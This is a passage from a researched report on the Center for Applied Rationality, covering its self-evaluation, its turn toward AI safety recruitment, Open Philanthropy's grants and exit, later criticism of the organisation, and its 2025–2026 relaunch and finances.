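Neither method corrects for the AI programs attracting people who already cared about AI. These people were more likely to take up the work whatever they attended, so the programs may explain only part of the difference. The scale was also crude. CFAR thought impact varied by more than two orders of magnitude and found it hard to say whether an outstanding case deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200.

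In July 2017, CFAR staff asked 29 of the highest-impact alumni for interviews, choosing people whose careers CFAR had plausibly affected. Two did not respond or did not want a profile, and CFAR dropped five of the other 27 because it seemed to have had little effect on their careers. CFAR judged that 13 of the remaining 22 had gained expected impact worth at least as much as a new hire at an EA organisation.

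CFAR was evaluating its own work, using testimony from people who often had friends or employers in the same community. It took some sensible precautions. Interviewers asked what a "counterfactual you" would be doing, so that a polite interviewee would be inclined to say "something valuable" instead of praising CFAR. They also asked about other influences and sent each profile to its subject to check.

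CFAR kept its 22 alumni profiles private because they contained personal information, and it acknowledged that this made its analysis harder for outsiders to evaluate. It also acknowledged that interviewing successful alumni could miss harm, since anyone CFAR had drawn away from better work would probably not be in the sample. But CFAR pointed out that the profiles would also miss benefits to other alumni and to people in the wider community who had never attended. Open Philanthropy later gathered its own evidence in a 2020 survey.

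### Newcomers and people already interested

Of the 22 people CFAR profiled, it included 12 for their impact on AI safety, nine of them in technical work. All 12 knew about AI safety before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. This fits the MIRI case studies, in which CFAR mostly helped people settle a decision they were already considering. Krakovna comes closest to being a newcomer, but she was involved with the Boston community for several years between the first camp and her job on DeepMind's safety team.

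Helping someone decide sooner is useful, especially in a field with few researchers, but it adds less than finding someone who would never otherwise have considered the work. It also depends on other organisations to interest people first. For four of the nine technical people, the most influential part of their involvement with CFAR was a program focused on AI, although only about one in nine of CFAR's programs had that focus.

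Newcomers were better represented in CFAR's wider count of alumni whose expected impact had increased. CFAR found an increase among 14% of people with no previous involvement in the EA or rationality communities, compared with 32% of those who had been involved. If these percentages cover all 894 alumni, about 100 of the 159 people counted were newcomers. CFAR did not report how many of them went into AI safety, and the total includes donors and organisers of local groups. The standard workshops may therefore have brought many new people into effective altruism but very few into alignment research.

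### CFAR's turn to AI safety

CFAR decided to concentrate on AI safety before finishing this study. On 3 December 2016, five months after the grant, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would try to improve the thinking of the fairly small groups of people working on existential risk. The people it had in mind included graduate students and researchers in AI and machine learning, which partly addressed Open Philanthropy's concern about their backgrounds. She argued that poor collective reasoning held the field back more than a lack of supporters did. CFAR would therefore teach general thinking skills rather than its own opinions about AI.

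Some readers thought an open commitment to AI would drive away the people CFAR needed to reach. One commenter on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, who had enjoyed a workshop that May, said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI. They also said that AI safety had "a huge image problem". Another commenter, who considered AI safety important, worried that participants would feel more pressure to accept this view without thinking it through, and suggested that CFAR keep its general mission and leave AI to a new organisation.

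Salamon answered that there was probably not enough money or staff to run a good separate organisation for general rationality. CFAR would continue its general workshops, at least for now, because it valued an independent community and still needed the revenue. She also said that Julia Galef would start a small project under CFAR to arrange double crux conversations, and that the project would take no position on AI.

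She returned to the objections on 12 December, in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*. She promised that CFAR would give participants the information they would want, even if it might lead them to what CFAR considered the wrong conclusion, and would introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever their views. But she said CFAR was too small to serve every cause equally. She also admitted that she had handled the matter badly in the past, particularly with Galef and another colleague who had joined in 2012 to build an organisation that favoured no cause.

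One donor, a lawyer working on homelessness, was not satisfied and expected to stop giving. The donor argued that staff who worked and socialised mainly with people worried about AI would be tempted to develop only methods of reasoning that supported the worry. The donor also argued that progress on AI risk was so hard to measure that CFAR might not notice if it was failing. Another commenter replied that people could coordinate better if they knew everyone around them was committed to AI safety.

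In *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, Zolayvar (2016) described CFAR's new mission as partly focused on AI safety. Salamon objected to that wording, proposed "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" instead, and asked for help saying this more clearly.

CFAR's impact study later gave the decision some support, since people already interested in AI safety were disproportionately likely to have a high impact. The study gave less support to the hope of improving how AI researchers think. In the discussion of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)*, a reader asked what had come of CFAR's earlier AI workshops, including one for machine learning researchers in September 2016. That workshop was meant to make researchers think more carefully about the effects of AI, and a year later CFAR still could not easily tell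 how well it had worked.

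## Renewal, exit and later developments, 2017 to 2026

Open Philanthropy renewed its general support in January 2018 with $1,000,000 over two years. It wrote that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement", but did not discuss them individually or name any that CFAR had missed. Outsiders can check some of the milestones against what CFAR published.

| Milestone | Outcome | Public evidence |
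|---|---|---|
| Metrics in use to guide programs | Partly met | Alumni survey in June 2017, but CFAR was still refining its measures that year |
| Published metrics | Met, late | Impact report of December 2017 |
| Better accounts and financial reports | Unknown | Only Open Philanthropy's overall verdict |
| Quarterly updates to supporters | Partly met | Several newsletters in 2017 |
| Quarterly financial reports to the board | Unknown | None |
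| Annual reviews and plans online | Partly met | A review for 2017, apparently none for 2016 |
| Better fundraising | Partly met | A successful campaign and an open house; nothing on the donor database |
| Clear staff roles | Unknown | None |
| Less staff time per participant | Unknown | None |

CFAR published the impact report on 16 December 2017, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. That was about five months after the 12-month deadline and a few weeks before the renewal.

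The clearest improvement was in fundraising. CFAR's 2017 winter campaign raised $759,829, exceeding its $740,000 target, whereas the campaign two years earlier had left it with hardly any reserves. Better donor relations may have helped, but donors may also have liked the new focus on AI safety or been reassured by Open Philanthropy's support. The repairs did not hold back the workshops for long. CFAR counted 167 new alumni in 2016 and 275 in 2017.

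Open Philanthropy had also listed questions to ask when it followed up on the grant. It never published its answers, and few of the questions can be answered from the public record.

| Follow-up question | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Did CFAR document plan changes? | Partly: it published totals but kept most individual profiles private |
| How many were there, and which mattered most? | Partly: 159 alumni with higher expected impact, but no public ranking of cases |
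| Were scholarship recipients impressive, and would they have come anyway? | Unknown |
| Did EuroSPARC attract good students, and did they and the instructors think it went well? | Unknown |
| Did the AI programs lead to hires at MIRI? | Yes for the 2015 program; unclear for later ones |
| Did other AI risk groups gain staff or donors through CFAR? | Partly: some alumni joined such groups, mostly by CFAR's own account |

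The 159 alumni had attended at various times since CFAR began, many of them before July 2016, so the figure cannot show how many plan changes the grant produced. Even less is known about the $100,000 for scholarships, because neither organisation published who received the scholarships or what the recipients did next.

In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $340,000 over two years to continue EuroSPARC, by then called the European Summer Program on Rationality. The program had grown from eight days to two weeks and took about 40 students aged 16 to 19, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*. Open Philanthropy expected the program to direct participants towards problems the funder considered important. It probably didn't consider the pilot a failure, since it funded a program twice the size, but it didn't report how the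 students or instructors had rated the pilot. In 2019 the program became a separate organisation under Jan Kulveit.

### The second grant, 2018 and 2019

Under the renewal, Open Philanthropy would instead judge CFAR primarily on whether it provided "adequate evidence" that its programs improved people's careers, though it did not say how much evidence would be adequate. This test was closer to the purpose of the original grant than the earlier ones involving newsletters and donor databases.

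CFAR put more of its effort into recruiting for AI safety. MIRI (2019) recalled in a fundraising post that at the end of 2017 it had planned to hire "around ten new research staff over the next two years". In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop, and they held seven more that year. *CFAR: Progress Report & Future Plans* (CFAR, 2019) described these workshops as designed to recruit and train programmers. The workshops took up about a third of CFAR's staff time, while its total number of workshop days stayed roughly constant from 2017 to 2019.

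CFAR's management came into question again in September 2018, after a volunteer council that handled disputes among alumni had mishandled allegations of sexual harassment and other manipulative behaviour by a community member. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had replaced Pete Michaud as executive director that February, disbanded the council and apologised. He said CFAR, not the volunteers, was to blame for any lack of resources or oversight. CFAR published a longer account of its mistakes in March 2019.

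The affair led CFAR to skip its fundraiser that winter, and it ran short of money. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants with money from EA donors, gave it $150,000, about 17% of the $875,150 granted in that round (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). Oliver Habryka, who investigated the grant, had many concerns about CFAR's future but preferred not to attach conditions. He planned to talk to most of the staff and then either recommend conditional funding, advise against further grants, or accept CFAR's plans.

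The fund recommended another $150,000 in August, but a private donor paid it instead. Habryka said the last of the three outcomes came closest to describing this one. He added that he was not endorsing CFAR's long-term plans and that how well it made decisions had influenced him more.

### The exit grant

In its December 2019 financial overview, CFAR told supporters that Open Philanthropy, which had been giving it about $500,000 a year, would not continue general support "at this time". Open Philanthropy was instead recommending what CFAR called a partial exit grant of $375,000. An exit grant is a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other funders. CFAR had enough money for about 12 months and generally aimed for 18.

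Open Philanthropy made the grant in February 2020 and said it would cover about one year of operations. Claire Zabel had taken over from Nick Beckstead as grant investigator. The grant brought CFAR's total general support from Open Philanthropy to $2,410,000.

| Date | Grant for general support | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | First grant, including $120,000 for EuroSPARC | $1,035,000 |
| January 2018 | Renewal | $1,000,000 |
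| February 2020 | Exit grant | $375,000 |
| Total | | $2,410,000 |

Open Philanthropy continued to support the high school programs through CFAR. It recommended $560,000 for SPARC and related activities in January 2018, and in 2022 it recommended another $700,000 over two years.

Open Philanthropy gave no public reason for the exit, and neither did CFAR when it announced the decision. The closest thing to an explanation from someone involved is a 2025 remark by Anna Salamon about CFAR's donors in general, which does not explain why Open Philanthropy stopped giving. She said that most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in other ways.

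Any further explanation is conjecture. The mishandled complaints could have revived the old doubts about management. Open Philanthropy's low estimate of the value of an extra MIRI researcher could also have counted against CFAR, although the funder had increased its own support for MIRI in 2017. Or CFAR may have failed the test set at the renewal. There is a little evidence for this in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, an appeal for donations dated 30 December, in which Telleen-Lawton (2019) was still promising posts about metrics after Open Philanthropy had made its decision. But CFAR could have shown Open Philanthropy its results in private.

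Telleen-Lawton wrote that CFAR's uncertain long-term funding made it hard to plan. The fundraiser brought in $225,552, more than the $200,000 target but far less than the $650,000 CFAR had hoped for at best. CFAR also had $260,000 in 2019 grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, and planned to ask it for $225,000 a year.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

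Open Philanthropy collected its own evidence on CFAR's influence only after deciding to end general support, so that evidence cannot explain the exit. From September to November 2020, at least eight months after the decision, Zabel and a colleague, Eli Rose, surveyed people who were doing or considering work that Open Philanthropy thought important for the long-term future, including AI safety, biosecurity and building the EA community.

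The survey was open only to people Open Philanthropy invited. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people with especially promising careers, preferably people the advisers had become aware of since mid-2017. Of the 242 people it invited, 217 replied. It paid each of them $200, or gave the money to a charity, for answering questions that took perhaps three hours. It then weighted each person by the expected value of their career, so that one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two with a weight of 50.

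Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways. Respondents first described, without seeing a list, what had increased their expected impact on the world, and chose the four most important factors. Open Philanthropy counted how often each influence was among the top four and how many people mentioned it at all. Respondents then rated each item on a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups connected with effective altruism. Each rating added 1, 3 or 10 points for helping or subtracted the same number for hindering. Finally, respondents picked the three items that had helped most.

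CFAR ranked fourth among the named people, organisations and other influences when Open Philanthropy counted top factors without weighting them, although fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents had listed it. It ranked much lower on some other measures. Rose placed it in a second tier with OpenAI and LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. The first tier included 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

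Respondents credited CFAR's main workshops as well as its AI programs. When they named a program that CFAR ran with MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave each organisation half the credit, as Salamon had recommended. The tiers don't reflect what each organisation cost, so they don't show whether CFAR was a better use of money than the others.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* estimates that most of the effects reported in the survey occurred between 2015 and 2018. That period includes the first general support grant, which makes the survey more relevant to the grants than most of the other evidence. But like CFAR's own interviews, the survey dealt mainly with success stories and would largely have missed anyone CFAR had driven away. Respondents also rated influences connected with the rationality community negatively more often than other influences, though Open Philanthropy did not publish the figure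 for CFAR.

People's memories were not very consistent either. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named one organisation or work as a top factor and then, once they saw the list, chose another ahead of it. Still, unlike the 2017 impact study, the survey did not depend on CFAR to choose the cases or judge their importance. It also found that CFAR had influenced some promising careers.

### The halt and the criticism, 2020 to 2022

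COVID-19 stopped the workshops in 2020. That June, CFAR instructor Adam Scholl told a reader who asked how CFAR was doing that the staff were on a sabbatical, part of which they had already planned. They were reading, and they were considering online workshops or mentoring. By September, CFAR was trying out a coaching program.

In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers CFAR had helped bring to MIRI, published a critical essay about her time at and around both organisations. She described secrecy and intense fear about AI, and compared her experience with reports from former members of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group. One commenter with close ties to CFAR replied that Taylor did not consider her experience unusually bad, since she guessed it was less traumatising than Google. The commenter still thought she had identified a real pattern, and admitted finding a lot of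 "doublethink" in their own attitude.

Readers also argued over how much CFAR had become a recruiting channel for MIRI. One reader understood Salamon to mean that CFAR had been about 60% "a hiring ground" from 2018 to 2020 but no longer was. Salamon predicted that it would not play the same role in the future.

In 2022 Salamon tried to explain why CFAR had not made more progress in developing a real art of rationality. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, she argued that taking the easier path gradually corrupts people's reasoning and values, as it had in self-help movements since the 1960s. She presented this as personal speculation and had low confidence in it.

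CFAR held four free workshops in the Czech Republic that autumn. They were its first workshops in nearly three years, and it described them as experimental.

### CFAR's return and its present aims

CFAR held its next mainline workshop in November 2025, after a small trial at a summer camp in June. When CFAR announced the workshop, Salamon wrote that in 2020 she had come to believe that too much of her earlier work, including recruitment for MIRI, relied on bringing large numbers of people into line with one another, and that this was useless in predictable ways. Such recruitment had been one of Open Philanthropy's main reasons for supporting CFAR in 2016.

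Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, responded that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He said some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, often without telling them, and he did not trust the same people to do better now. He thought more than 95% of participants had been unaffected. Sabien gave few specifics, and one reader objected that CFAR could not respond to the accusation without them.

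Salamon replied that she had always felt a duty of care and generally told participants when she hoped to recruit them. Someone who had worked with her agreed, acknowledging tensions at the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops but saying the organisers had stated openly that they were recruiting for MIRI.

In a fundraising post for CFAR at the end of 2025, Salamon conceded part of the criticism. She wrote that she had been frightened about AI "all the time" and had valued participants mainly for whether they might do good safety work, donate or spread the community's culture. Staff had often worked more than 60 hours a week. CFAR now employs its instructors very part-time and no longer aims to recruit people for AI safety. About two-thirds of what it teaches is classic material, and participants are meant to test the techniques instead of deferring to the instructors.

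Money is tight under the new model. CFAR received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor in 2025, but by the end of the year it had $129,000, enough for about four months. The November workshop had lost about $28,400, even though CFAR charged $2,000 to $5,000 according to income. Salamon's budget for 2026 included these net costs:

| Item | Expected net cost in 2026 |
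|---|---|
| General administration | $72,000 |
| About four workshops | $130,600 |
| Curriculum development | $25,000 |
| Venue in Bodega Bay, after bookings and savings | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Total | about $248,000 to $278,000 |

She hoped for $200,000 in donations. If the new approach could not cover its costs, she planned to close CFAR rather than go back to raising money on the promise of helping with AI risk.

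CFAR later reported on the funding site Manifund that the fundraiser fell short of its goal. It scheduled two workshops in 2026, one in January and one from 30 September to 4 October, instead of the four in the budget. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, posted on 3 December, Kingsley and pregreene (2026) announced another for 23 to 27 March 2027 in the San Francisco Bay Area. They want it to feel like "a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists", and their announcement does not mention AI.
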